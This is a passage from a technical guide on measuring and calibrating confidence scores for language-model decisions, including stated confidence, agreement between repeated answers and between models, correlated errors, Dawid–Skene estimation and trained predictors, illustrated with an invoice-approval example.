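Sun and colleagues conclude that a model's stated confidence ranks cases well once converted to a probability of "yes". They measured this by the area under the precision–recall curve, which shows how well a score ranks true "yes" cases above true "no" cases. Stated confidence averaged 0.80 after an adjustment meant to put chance performance at 0 and perfect performance at 1.

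That average of 0.80 looks better than it is, because it should be compared with 0.5, not with 0. GPT-5 nano gave the same confidence for every case, so its score contained no information, and its accuracy was about what it would have got by always answering "yes". Its raw area was still between 0.81 and 0.83, or 0.5 after the adjustment. These values come from drawing a straight line between the two ends of the curve, which overstates the performance of scores with few distinct values.

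The measure also rises with the accuracy of the decisions, even when the stated confidence adds no information. If the invoice company's model stated 0.95 on every invoice, the probability of yes would be 0.95 for approvals and 0.05 for refusals. Because the model approves 92.8% of payable invoices and refuses 89.9% of the others, the ROC area for separating payable from non-payable invoices would be (0.928 + 0.899) / 2 = 0.91. The area for separating right decisions from wrong ones, which an operator needs when deciding what to review, would be 0.50.

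### Combining ten requests

Ten requests per case reliably produced more thresholds, but they improved ranking mainly for weak models. For Llama 3.1 8B, which was right on 66% of questions about whether one sentence follows from another, combining ten rewordings raised the area under the precision–recall curve from 0.80 to 0.95. But combined rewordings beat stated confidence in only nine of the 25 pairings, and combined sub-questions did so in only four. When the model was more than about 90% accurate, combining lowered the area by 0.048 on average. Some of that loss may occur because the measure favours coarse scores. But a measure based on right and wrong decisions also showed no overall gain, with stated confidence ahead in 12 pairings and the rescaled sub-question score ahead in 10.

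Some combinations failed badly. For GPT-4.1 mini on general yes-or-no questions, the sub-questions reduced the area from 0.976 to 0.772, while the rewordings kept it at 0.961. Plain averaging of the sub-questions also failed when high answers pointed to "yes" for some and "no" for others. Learned weights correct for this but need labelled cases, at least 155 in this study. The method also takes ten requests per decision. For a strong model, Sun and colleagues therefore recommend combining only when the operator needs finer thresholds.

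They suggest log-probabilities as a cheaper option where a service returns them, but these were available for only two of their nine models. Between 65% and 94% of the raw scores were above 0.99. Temperature scaling spreads them out by dividing each score's log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), by a constant T fitted on labelled cases. With T = 4, scores of 0.999 and 0.9999 become 0.85 and 0.91.

For GPT-4o mini, scaling raised coverage at a 5% error rate from at most 5% to between 63% and 75%. Scaling did not change the order of the cases, and the gain came entirely from the study's use of a fixed list of thresholds about 0.005 apart. An operator who can set a threshold at 0.9995 would get the same coverage without scaling.

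All three datasets were in English, and every question had two outcomes. Between 62% and 66% of the answers were "yes", so the results may not hold when one outcome is rare, as in a fraud check where 1% of cases are positive.

### A warning and an argument for both sides

Hsiao tested whether a better prompt could make stated confidence more useful when a language model judges text. The basic prompt asked for "true" or "false" and a confidence score from 0 to 100, and explained what each range meant. For example, 95 to 100 meant that no other interpretation was possible. Hsiao then added a warning that begins, "You have been consistently overconfident in past evaluations," and an instruction to argue for "true", then for "false", and only then decide, all in one reply.

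On 2,700 checks of whether a text was faithful to its source, the two additions together reduced Claude Sonnet 4.5's calibration error from 8.9% to 3.8%. (The paper's table of all models gives 9.1% and 3.3%.) The error fell for all ten models in this test, by 1.8 to 6.8 percentage points.

Most of the improvement came from the warning. Alone, it lowered the error by an average of 4.5 points on older models and 3.6 on newer ones, while arguing both sides alone barely changed it. For GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, adding the two-sided argument to the warning raised the error by about two points, but arguing both sides made most models use more of the scale. Using both together lowered balanced accuracy by 1.8 points on older models and raised it by 0.7 on newer ones.

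An operator with labelled decisions could also rescale inflated figures, so the warning is most useful when labels are scarce. Hsiao's version includes a line that the model is especially overconfident when it answers "false". If the invoice company copied that line for refusals, the model might state too little confidence in refusals that were reliable.

Hsiao also compared stated confidence with G-Eval, which prompts the model for a rating and averages the possible ratings, weighted by their token probabilities. If the model gives "3" a probability of 0.4 and "4" a probability of 0.6, the score is 3.6. The test used news summaries that experts had rated for consistency, coherence and relevance. From GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, stated confidence agreed steadily more with the experts, while G-Eval's agreement went up and down. On the GPT-5 models, agreement also fell less for stated confidence than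 for G-Eval as the task became more subjective. Hsiao concludes that stated confidence is now a better signal than log-probabilities on recent GPT models.

The evidence for that conclusion is narrow. The study covers up to 18 models, but the comparison with G-Eval covers only four, all from OpenAI, because other leading services do not return log-probabilities across several generations. The comparison measures agreement with expert ratings, not how well a score separates right decisions from wrong ones. The study also leaves out tasks with a checkable answer, such as coding and mathematics. A decision about an invoice is probably more like the faithfulness checks than like rating a summary's coherence, but an operator cannot tell from Hsiao's data how many of those checks could be automated at a fixed error rate.

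### Stated probabilities in pairwise judging

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) compared stated probabilities with log-probabilities on 490 pairs of chatbot responses. One method prompted the model for the probability that response A was better than response B. The other used the probabilities of the tokens "A" and "B" when the model picked a winner. The table groups the pairs by the probability given to A and shows how often A won.

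| Range | Stated probability (average) | A won | Log-probability method (average) | A won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0.2 | 0.17 | 12% | 0.03 | 31% |
| 0.2–0.4 | 0.29 | 41% | 0.31 | 57% |
| 0.4–0.6 | 0.43 | 53% | 0.50 | 38% |
| 0.6–0.8 | 0.69 | 46% | 0.69 | 36% |
| 0.8–1 | 0.88 | 76% | 0.98 | 61% |

The average gap between probability and outcome was 0.12 for stated probabilities and 0.27 for log-probabilities. Each range counts equally in these averages, however many pairs it contains. Most log-probability scores were in the top and bottom ranges, where the gaps were 0.37 and 0.29, so weighting by the number of pairs would not lower that method's average.

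Stated probabilities were still unreliable in the middle of the scale. When the model gave A a probability of about 0.69, A won only 46% of the time, less often than when it gave A 0.43. Only the two ends gave a clear signal. With 490 pairs in five groups, chance could explain some of this.

Asking the judge about both responses together also avoided many ties. When it scored each response separately from 0 to 100, it used only about 20 different numbers, and about 67% of comparisons between responses to the same prompt ended in a tie. Ties are a problem when a system has to choose between options, such as two departments for a support ticket.

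### Why the results conflict

The studies disagree partly because they tested different models. The ROC area for separating right answers from wrong ones by stated confidence was 0.51 to 0.63 in Xiong and colleagues' tests and 0.74 to 0.88 in Dai and Wang's, which used newer models. The questions also differed, so better models may not explain the whole increase. In a test of 15 models on 200 private multiple-choice questions, ffrench-Constant and colleagues found that the larger model of each generation always had the better Brier score. Five of the 15 scored worse than random guessing with a stated confidence of 25% on every question. The worst was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small model that was newer than most of the others.

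The same model can do well in one test and poorly in another. Gemini 3.1 Pro shared the best Brier score in *ConfidenceBench*, at 0.103. It was right 82.7% of the time, so a constant confidence of 0.827 would have scored 0.143, and its stated figures must have carried some information about which answers were right. Yet in Dai and Wang's test it stated its confidence as 100 on most questions, and with Hsiao's basic prompt it had the second-highest calibration error of ten models. The questions may explain the difference. A quarter of those in *ConfidenceBench* asked for facts that the model could not know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk, and the prompt gave 25 as the right figure for a guess. Recognising such questions is easier than spotting a subtle mistake on an invoice.

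The language of the questions can also affect calibration. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) compared stated confidence with token probabilities on multiple-choice questions. The two were about equally well calibrated in English, but stated confidence was worse in African languages, with an ECE of 0.561 against 0.429 for token probabilities. Stated confidence was also worse at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones in both English and African languages, and more of its replies were unreadable.

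Other conflicts come from the choice of measure. Tian and colleagues emphasised calibration, where stated confidence did well, while Xiong and colleagues also reported ranking, where it did badly. Sun and colleagues measured how well "yes" cases ranked above "no" cases, which gives higher numbers than ranking right decisions above wrong ones. Whether stated confidence beats log-probabilities also depends on what each study used for the comparison. Tian and colleagues used repeated answers as a stand-in, Landesberg used the token for a bare choice, and Hsiao used an average over possible ratings.

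### A procedure and its checks

*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) treats a stated figure as one noisy observation, not as a probability. A procedure for the invoice company can start from the same assumption:

1. Ask for the decision first and then for the probability that it is right, as a whole number from 0 to 20. Explain what 0, 10 and 20 mean, and don't ask for decimals.
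2. Prepare a few versions of the prompt, such as one with a general warning against overconfidence and one that also argues both sides. Compare them on the same labelled decisions, and use fresh labels for the final checks.
3. Store the original reply. If the figure is missing, unreadable or below 10, send the invoice to a person.
4. Replace each stated value with the measured accuracy of the decisions that had it, separately for approvals and refusals. Merge neighbouring values or use shrinkage where labels are few.
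5. If too many invoices share one value, split them by facts such as whether the supplier is new. This adds information that the stated figure may lack.

Before the company acts on the score, it should pass these checks:

- **Readable replies.** Almost every reply should contain a usable figure, including replies about long or unusual invoices. An evaluation should count the failures.
- **Unchanged decisions.** Asking for confidence can change the answer. In *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, the prompts with and without a stated figure led to the same choice on only 73% of questions in African languages. The company should check that accuracy has not fallen.
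- **Usable thresholds.** A table like the one above shows each available combination of coverage and error rate. At least one has to meet the error target without sending reviewers more than they can handle.
- **Ranking of right over wrong.** The ROC area should be clearly above 0.5 among approvals and among refusals, not only for all decisions together.
- **Enough labels at the threshold.** If 24% of invoices have the top value, a random sample of 500 contains about 120 of them. That is enough to show an error rate below 5% if no more than one is wrong.
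- **A gain over group accuracy.** In the invented table, the best threshold is 0.98, and the weekly cost is 24 × $200 + 7,600 × $10 = $80,800. Sorting invoices by decision and supplier cost $70,000 without any stated confidence, so this score would not be worth using on its own.

The company should repeat the checks whenever the model, the prompt or the reasoning setting changes.

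## Comparing repeated answers and answers from different models

A stated confidence figure comes from a single reply. An operator can also send the same case to one model several times, or to several models, and use how much the answers agree as a substitute for a confidence score. This takes more requests, but it needs only the text of the answers.

### Vote share

For one invoice, the procedure is:

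1. Send the same prompt n times as separate requests.
2. Count the replies that say "pay" and the replies that say "refuse".
3. Take the answer with more votes as the decision, and its votes divided by n as the score.

If eight of ten replies say "pay", the decision is "pay" and the score is 0.8. An unreadable reply counts for neither answer, so it lowers the score. The idea comes from self-consistency, a 2022 technique. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) describes it as sampling several lines of reasoning and keeping the most frequent final answer. The technique was meant to make answers more accurate, and the vote share was only later used as a confidence score.

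The score is coarse because, with two outcomes, the majority share cannot fall below one half. Ten readable replies allow only six values, from 0.5 to 1.0, and n replies allow about n/2. In Sun and colleagues' tests, stated confidence also took a median of six distinct values, but it needed one request instead of ten.

The share is also imprecise. If the model would answer "pay" 80% of the time in the long run, ten replies will all be "pay" about 11% of the time and will give a share of 0.7 or less about 32% of the time. Two invoices with the same long-run share can therefore fall on opposite sides of a threshold.

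If each call costs one cent, nine extra calls for each of 10,000 invoices cost the company $900 a week. That is as much as 90 reviews at $10 each, where the $10 includes the cost of errors that remain after review. An operator can save some of this money by stopping early when the first replies agree. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, simulated such a rule on stored answers. The rule needed an average of 19.8 calls instead of 50, and the majority answer was wrong no more often.

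### Free-text answers and semantic entropy

Counting votes is harder when the answer is free text. If the company asks why an invoice should be refused, "the goods never arrived" and "there is no record of delivery" give the same reason in different words. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, group answers by meaning before comparing them. Two answers belong to the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question, and a language model makes that judgement. The spread over the groups is the semantic entropy:

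H = −Σ p(g) · log₂ p(g)

The sum is over the groups, and p(g) is the share of answers in group g. Base-2 logarithms give entropy in bits. If nine of ten answers have one meaning and the tenth has another, H = 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322 = 0.47 bits. Ten answers with the same meaning give 0 bits, an even split between two meanings gives 1, and ten different meanings give 3.32. High entropy means low confidence, so the operator has to reverse the scale, then use labelled decisions to convert the score into a probability.

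The original version of semantic entropy weights each answer by its token probabilities. Farquhar and colleagues also offer the version above for services that return no probabilities. It only counts answers, and they found that it works about as well. For a choice between "pay" and "refuse", semantic entropy adds nothing to the vote share, because it depends only on that share and ranks the invoices in the same order.

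Semantic entropy had an average ROC area of 0.79 for separating right answers from wrong ones across 30 combinations of task and model, with ten answers per question, compared with 0.69 for entropy that ignored meaning. The tests used early models, such as Llama 2, and withheld the source passages because the models made too few mistakes to study when they had them. The invoice company's model is given the document, so its mistakes may be of a different kind. Grouping answers by meaning can also fail. In one example, "1998" and "1 October 1998" went into separate groups, and the entropy was high although either date would have been acceptable.

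### Stable answers can be wrong

Repeated answers can agree and still be false. Farquhar and colleagues designed their method for arbitrary errors, which change from one attempt to the next, and warn that it does not help with systematic errors. If a model misreads a tax rule in the same way in all ten replies, the agreement score is 1.0.

Suppose the invoice company's model gives unanimous answers on 7,500 invoices and is wrong on 500 of them. The other 2,500 invoices contain the remaining 300 errors. The vote share carries information, because the error rate is 6.7% in the first group and 12% in the second. But 6.7% is above the 5% break-even point, so acting on the unanimous answers and reviewing the other invoices would cost $125,000 a week, more than the $100,000 for reviewing everything.

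Ding's experiment shows how large this problem can be on hard questions. In a graduate computer science course, 53 participants collected 265,000 answers from three sizes of GPT-4.1, with 50 answers per question. The questions covered graduate-level science, with four options each, and competition mathematics. The rank correlation between the majority answer's vote share and whether that answer was correct ranged from 0.20 to 0.59, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one.

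GPT-4.1, the largest model, did worst. It gave the same answer at least 80% of the time on 77% of the science questions, and 48% of those answers were wrong. Selecting for agreement barely helped, since its majority answers were right 48% of the time overall and 52% when agreement was high. For GPT-4.1 mini with step-by-step reasoning, only 28% of the high-agreement answers were wrong. These error rates do not carry over to routine decisions, because those are easier and a few of the answer keys may contain mistakes. Still, the results show that an operator cannot read a vote share of 0.8 as an 80% chance of being right.

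On easier questions, stated confidence can be a better signal than agreement between repeated answers. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* tested both on 100 trivia questions with two model families. Stated confidence had ROC areas of 0.96 and 0.94, compared with 0.77 and 0.79 for agreement with three further answers. All three further answers agreed with the wrong answer in four of one model's nine errors and two of the other's eight. Three further answers allow only four levels of agreement, so ties probably explain part of the gap. Ding compared the signals on 50 science questions and found a slightly higher rank correlation for vote share than for stated confidence (0.31 against 0.21), but the sample was too small to show which was better.

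### Temperature, wording and order

Repeating a request is useful only if the answers can vary. Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each token. At a temperature near zero, a model gives almost the same reply every time, so almost every invoice would get a score of 1.0. Farquhar and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1.

Where a service fixes the temperature, the operator has to test whether the answers vary enough. Ding could not set the temperature when testing three Claude models on 48 science questions, with ten requests each. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rank correlation between agreement and correctness was 0.74, and 20% of the high-agreement answers were wrong. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 80% agreement on 88% of the questions, and 36% of those answers were wrong. The company could send 50 labelled invoices ten times each and check whether the answers ever differ, and whether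 they differ more often on wrong decisions.

If repeated answers to the same input rarely differ, the company can vary the input instead, by rewording the question or changing the order of the options or sentences. Xie and colleagues describe a method that scores an answer by how often it appears across different prompts, and report that calibration improved with more prompts. The rewordings have to keep the question's meaning, because changing it can change the right answer.

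If the options always appear in the same order, a model that tends to pick a certain position can seem confident in its answer. Shuffling the options can reveal this. Ding shuffled the options of 48 science questions, and the majority answer kept the same content under every order on only 35% of them for GPT-4.1 mini and 56% for GPT-4.1. The invoice company could list "pay" first in half of the requests and "refuse" first in the other half. If the votes change with the order, the invoice should go to a person.

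### Agreement between different models

A second model may not share the first one's systematic errors, so agreement between models could be stronger evidence than agreement between repeated answers. How much stronger depends on how often the models fail on the same cases.

Suppose three models each decide 90% of yes-or-no cases correctly. If their errors are independent, all three are right on 0.9³ = 72.9% of cases and all three are wrong on 0.1³ = 0.1%. A unanimous answer is then right 72.9 / 73.0 = 99.9% of the time.

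Now suppose all three models fail together on 5% of cases. To keep its overall accuracy at 90%, each model must fail independently on 5.3% of the remaining cases. All three are then right on 0.95 × 0.947³ = 80.8% of cases.

| | Independent errors | Shared failure on 5% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| All three right | 72.9% | 80.8% |
| All three wrong | 0.1% | 5.0% |
| Unanimous | 73.0% | 85.8% |
| Right when unanimous | 99.9% | 94.2% |

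The error rate among unanimous cases rises from 0.14% to 5.8%, which is too high for the invoice company to act on unanimous answers. Coverage also rises, from 73% to 86%, so without an audit the second system would look better.

Kohli (2026) found a real case much like the second column in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Nine models from seven families chose one of three labels for how two sentences relate, and the majority view of 100 people served as the right answer. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item. Unanimous answers were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 63.1% for items with any disagreement, so unanimity helped identify the items more likely to be right but did not guarantee a right answer.

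Kohli expresses the loss as an effective number of votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of models and φ is the average correlation between their errors. Nine models with φ = 0.39 are worth about 2.2 independent votes, and even an unlimited number of such models would be worth only 1/φ, or about 2.6. Changing the wording, label order or temperature hardly affected φ, while step-by-step reasoning raised it to 0.46.

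### How often models fail together

Other studies also find that models' errors are strongly correlated. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models. When two models both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one leaderboard (33% expected by chance) and 42% on another (13% expected by chance). More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. For forecasts, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 among GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

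In a yes-or-no decision, two wrong models always give the same wrong answer, so the company needs to know how often both are wrong on the same invoice. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) measures how often every model in a group gets the same question wrong. For 15 current models, this happened on about 3% of questions in each of two test sets. For 67 models on a mathematics test, it happened on 17 of 330 questions, or 5.2%.

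Chen also proves that correlations between pairs of models do not determine this rate. For example, suppose each of three models is wrong on 10% of cases and each pair is wrong together on 4%. The correlation for every pair is then 0.33, but all three could be wrong together on 0% to 4% of cases. Unanimous yes-or-no answers would be right 100% of the time if the three were never wrong together, and 95.1% of the time if they were wrong together on 4% of cases. The company therefore has to count how often the models are all wrong together in its own labelled decisions.

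Shared errors also limit majority voting. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the vote did not always select the right answer. An operator with one clearly better model should probably keep that model's decision and use the others only to score confidence in it.

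Choosing a second model from another company may help less than expected. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models are wrong together:

both wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the error rates and ρ is the correlation between the errors. The invoice company's model is wrong on 8% of invoices. If the company adds a related model with the same error rate and a correlation of 0.36, both models are wrong on 3.3% of invoices. If it instead adds an unrelated model with a lower correlation of 0.26 but an error rate of 13%, both are wrong on 3.4%, so the lower correlation does not reduce the share of invoices that both get wrong.

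Gorbett and colleagues found something similar when they trained classifiers on the internal states of 15 open models to tell true claims from false ones. Pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both classifiers accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

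They also describe a way to detect some shared errors without labels. The company could ask two models, in separate requests, whether it is true that "this invoice should be paid" and that "this invoice should be refused". If both models accept both statements, they have both accepted the false one. How often this happens gives a minimum rate of shared error, but it misses every case in which both models consistently give the wrong answer.

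### Dawid–Skene estimation

Dawid–Skene estimation, a statistical method from 1979, tries to infer each model's accuracy from the votes alone. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) sets out its two steps, which alternate until the estimates settle:

1. **Estimate the right answers.** For each case, calculate the probability of each outcome from the votes, giving more weight to models that currently appear more accurate.
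2. **Estimate the models.** Treat those probabilities as the truth, and recalculate how common each outcome is and how often each model gives each answer when a given outcome is right.

The method can start from a simple majority vote, and the final probabilities serve as confidence scores. It works because independent models can agree often only if they are accurate. If two models have the same accuracy a for both outcomes, they agree on a² + (1 − a)² of cases. Three independent models that are each 90% accurate therefore agree in pairs on 82% of cases, and solving the equation for a recovers the 90%. (It also gives 10%, which the method avoids by assuming that models do better than chance.)

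Shared errors break this reasoning. In the example with a 5% shared failure, each pair agrees on 90.5% of cases, and the same equation gives an accuracy of 95% instead of 90% because it counts the shared mistakes as right answers. The method would then give a unanimous answer a probability above 99.9%, when the true probability is 94.2%. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) constructs a case with three annotators in which assuming independence leads to the wrong label with near certainty, even though each annotator's accuracy figure is correct.

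In Kohli's test, Dawid–Skene estimation was right on 70.7% of the sentence pairs, compared with 72.0% for the majority vote. On another dataset, it was right on 89.5%, compared with 88.7%. Balasubramanian and colleagues replaced the independence assumption with a model of how pairs of judges vote together. When six language models judged whether a passage answers a question, their method was 90% accurate, compared with 82% for a weighted vote. On two other tasks, accuracy rose from 72% to 79% and from 61% to 68%. These results measure only the accuracy of the combined answer, so they do not show that its probabilities are calibrated.

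*IFRS Compliance Verification* (2026) cites research showing that even a small amount of labelled data substantially improves the method's estimates. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) applied the method to two language models and started it from 400 human labels. Labels matter even more with only two models, because the votes contain too little information to determine both accuracies. But an operator with 400 labels can also measure directly how often the models are right when they agree.

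### Sending doubtful cases to a stronger model

When answers disagree, the case can go to a stronger model instead of a person. Mudgal tested this in *Can Small Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (September 2026), using models small enough to run on a laptop. The small model answered each question five times. If the semantic entropy exceeded a threshold set on 15 labelled examples, a larger model answered instead. In one case, the small model's token probabilities indicated no uncertainty, but its five answers were D, A, B, D and C, which gives an entropy of 1.92 bits. This was above the threshold of 1.34, so the question went to the larger model, which correctly answered B.

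Across seven pairs of models and five datasets, accuracy rose by an average of 22.0 percentage points when the larger model came from a different family and 6.8 points when it came from the same one. Both cross-family pairs used Phi-3.5-mini as the larger model, so its quality probably explains the difference. Entropy routing was the best method in 13 of the 35 combinations, and the small model alone was best in 11. Routing used about 640 tokens per question, compared with 2 to 120 for a single answer.

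The evidence that entropy chose the right questions to send to the larger model is weak. Each combination had only 20 to 50 questions, and none of the methods sent every question, or a random share, to that model. Some of the small models also scored far below chance. Llama 3.2 1B got 0% on a task with two options, which suggests the software could not read its answers, so part of the gain may come from better formatting. Gemma 3 1B gave consistent answers even when they were wrong, so its entropy stayed near zero and routing did not help.

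Routing also fails when the second model is no better. Ding simulated sending low-agreement questions to a larger model in the GPT-4.1 family. The best arrangement answered 36% of the science questions correctly, while GPT-4.1 mini alone answered 40% correctly.

### Combining agreement with stated confidence

A long answer can contain right and wrong statements, so a single score may not help a reviewer much. A refusal letter might claim that the goods never arrived and that the total does not match the order, and only one of these may be true. In August 2026, Abbasli, Wang and Toyoda (2026), in *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models*, proposed splitting the answer into short claims and scoring each one:

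confidence = α × frequency + (1 − α) × verification

Frequency is the share of sampled answers that contain the claim. For models without token probabilities, verification is the model's stated confidence in the claim. The weight α, between 0 and 1, is set using labelled data. If a claim about a missing delivery appears in six of ten answers and has a stated confidence of 0.9, its score is 0.75 when α = 0.5.

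The results depend heavily on the questions. On trivia, GPT-4o's scores had an ECE of 0.006. Their ROC area was 0.62, lower than the 0.77 of a simpler score based on the probability of the whole answer. On questions built around common misconceptions, the ECE was 0.412 and the ROC area was 0.37, which is worse than chance.

These results give little support for combining the two signals. For GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, the reported weights were all 0 or 1, so each result used only one signal. (A weight of 0 was also the default when no tuning data was available.) Smaller models did use a mixture on the trivia questions. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* likewise found no reliable benefit from a fixed mixture of agreement and stated confidence. A mixture could still give the invoice company more thresholds by separating invoices that have the same vote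 share, but the company would need labelled decisions to check that the extra levels improve the ranking.

For GPT-4o on the misconception questions, cross-examining the answer for contradictions worked better than either signal. This method had an ECE of 0.112, about a quarter of the claim-level score's.

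## Getting the probability from a second model

Agreement between answers shows how stable a decision is. A second model can instead estimate whether a particular decision is right, even if the first model returns only text. The invoice company could use four kinds of second model.

| Second model | What it reads | What it learned from | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained predictor | The invoice, the decision and any explanation | Labelled decisions | Collecting labels; very little per case afterwards |
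| Open stand-in | The invoice | General text | Running an open model once per case |
| Language-model judge | The invoice, the decision and sometimes the explanation | General text and its maker's further training | One more request per case |
| Decision model | The invoice and a fixed question | Its maker's training | A small fee per case |

Whichever it chooses, the company still needs some labelled decisions of its own to calibrate the score.

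### Predictors trained on labelled decisions

A predictor learns from past decisions which ones tend to be wrong:

1. Collect past decisions and mark each one right or wrong.
2. Pass the invoice, the decision and any explanation through an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
3. Fit a classifier that predicts the right-or-wrong label from those numbers.
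4. For each new decision, compute the numbers in the same way and use the classifier's output as the score.

The simplest classifier is logistic regression, where x is the list of numbers and the fitting process chooses the weights w and the constant b:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

This extends the group-accuracy method. The classifier weighs many features at once, so two approvals for established suppliers can get different scores.

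Alves and Vermeersch tested such predictors in the reading-comprehension experiment that earlier sections drew on. Gemma 2 2B produced about 88,000 answers for training and 10,705 for testing. Software marked the answers against reference answers, and 81% of the test answers were right. Three predictors read only the passage, the question and the answer. A fourth, a classifier called a probe, read Gemma's internal state at the last token of the answer. An operator can't access that state in a closed model.

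| Score | ROC area | ECE | Ranking term | Coverage at 95% accuracy | The same, on new datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe of internal states | 0.88 | 0.22 | 0.064 | 62% | 20.7% |
| Text-only predictors (three) | 0.80 | 0.23–0.30 | 0.06 | 9–23% | 0.3–0.4% |
| Log-probabilities of the answer | 0.80 | 0.11 | 0.051 | 15% | 0.3% |
| Decision model (Laya) | 0.74 | 0.07 | 0.029 | 0.2% | 0% |
| Language-model judge | 0.72 | 0.07 | 0.029 | 0.5% | 0% |
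| Stated confidence | 0.57 | 0.07 | 0.012 | 0% | 0% |

The text-only predictors ranked answers as well as the log-probabilities did, so they are a reasonable replacement when a service doesn't return log-probabilities. The log-probabilities reached an area of 0.80 only when averaged over the answer alone, and 0.64 when averaged over the whole reply, including the formatting and a longer explanation. But the text-only predictors allowed far fewer answers to be automated than the probe did. At the 95% target, the best of them left a review queue in which 24% of the answers were wrong, compared with 19% of all answers, so reviewers would have found errors only slightly faster than in a random sample.

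Stated confidence and the judge had two of the lowest expected calibration errors (ECE), but their scores allowed almost no decisions to be automated. The scores clustered near 81%, the average accuracy, which keeps the ECE low without separating right answers from wrong ones. Stated confidence also took only 8 distinct values, and no threshold on it reached even 90% accuracy. Rescaling cut the ECE of every method to 0.02 or less, but the methods still differed in how well they ranked right answers above wrong ones.

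Alves and Vermeersch then applied the same predictors, without refitting them, to 8,724 questions from six other datasets. The text-only predictors' average ROC area fell from 0.80 to 0.73. Their coverage at the 95% target fell to at most 0.4%, even when the thresholds were chosen using the new answers. Part of that drop comes from the questions, because Gemma answered only 65% of them correctly, but the experiment can't separate this effect from the predictors getting worse at ranking answers. At a 90% target, the text-only predictors covered between 0.3% and 5.5% of the new answers, while the decision model, which had no training on either set of questions, covered 10.5%. For the invoice company, a predictor trained on one kind of invoice may therefore be of little use on another.

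The results come from one small model and mostly from one type of question. Only 164 test questions were of another type. These were about common misconceptions, and no method was clearly better than the others on them.

### Adding repeated answers as features

Pedapati, Dhurandhar and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Confidence Estimation via Black-Box Access*, trained a classifier on how much a model's answers vary. They asked each question unchanged and also altered it in four ways: translating the text into French and back, reordering sentences, repeating sentences that contain names, and removing common words such as "the". For each version, they collected five answers, counted how many different meanings the answers had and measured how many words the answers shared. They also measured whether two parts of a long answer contradicted each other. They then used logistic regression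 on 1,000 labelled questions to turn these features into a confidence score.

On four sets of questions, the classifier's ROC area for GPT-4's answers was between 0.91 and 0.96. The best alternative, an average of five stated confidence figures, scored between 0.86 and 0.94. The classifier's lead was only 0.02 to 0.05, and it needed about 25 answers per question. It helped weaker models more. For Mistral 7B on reading comprehension, its area was 0.84, compared with 0.70 for the best alternative. For summaries written by BART, an older model, its area was only 0.57.

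The classifier also worked on answers from models it was not trained on. When Pedapati and colleagues trained it on one model's answers and tested it on another's answers to the same set of questions, the area fell by at most 0.08 on the question-answering tasks. On GPT-4's answers to reading questions, a classifier trained on Llama 2's answers scored 0.90, compared with 0.91 for one trained on GPT-4's. This suggests that the invoice company might keep its predictor after changing models, although it would have to check the threshold again. Pedapati and colleagues expect transfer to a different set of questions to be harder.

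For a choice between "pay" and "refuse", each way of altering the invoice would produce one vote share, and the classifier would learn how much weight to give each share. The company would have to make sure that the alterations don't change the right answer, as reordering the lines of an invoice could.

### A predictor trained on many models

Hayes, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Pinocchio*, trained a single predictor for answers from many different models. They fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, on 32,419 graded answers to questions from 20 test sets. The answers came from seven models, including Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 and Kimi 3. The predictor reads a question and an answer and produces one of two tokens, which stand for "right" and "wrong". The probability of the "right" token is the score, so the operator gets a fine-grained number even if the answering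 model doesn't provide log-probabilities. A version about a tenth of the size ranks answers almost as well.

On 1,953 new answers, Pinocchio's ROC area was 0.86, compared with 0.61 for stated confidence and 0.65 for stated confidence combined with answer length. Part of that 0.86 comes from separating hard test sets from easy ones. The share of right answers was 17% on the hardest set and 88% on the easiest, so a score can rank answers well just by being lower on the hard sets. Within a single test set, the area averaged 0.79 and ranged from 0.56 to 0.96. This average is a better guide for the invoice company, whose cases all belong to one task. Pinocchio's input also included the names of the test set and the answering model, and without them the overall area fell to 0.81.

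Pinocchio's scores reflect the answer as well as the difficulty of the question. On 397 questions that some models answered correctly and others did not, it ranked right answers above wrong ones with an average area under the ROC curve of 0.73. A score based only on the question would get 0.5. Adding or removing words such as "maybe" changed the overall area by less than 0.02, so Pinocchio does not depend on hedging alone. But if the company's model returns only the word "pay", Pinocchio will have much less text to judge than it had in these tests.

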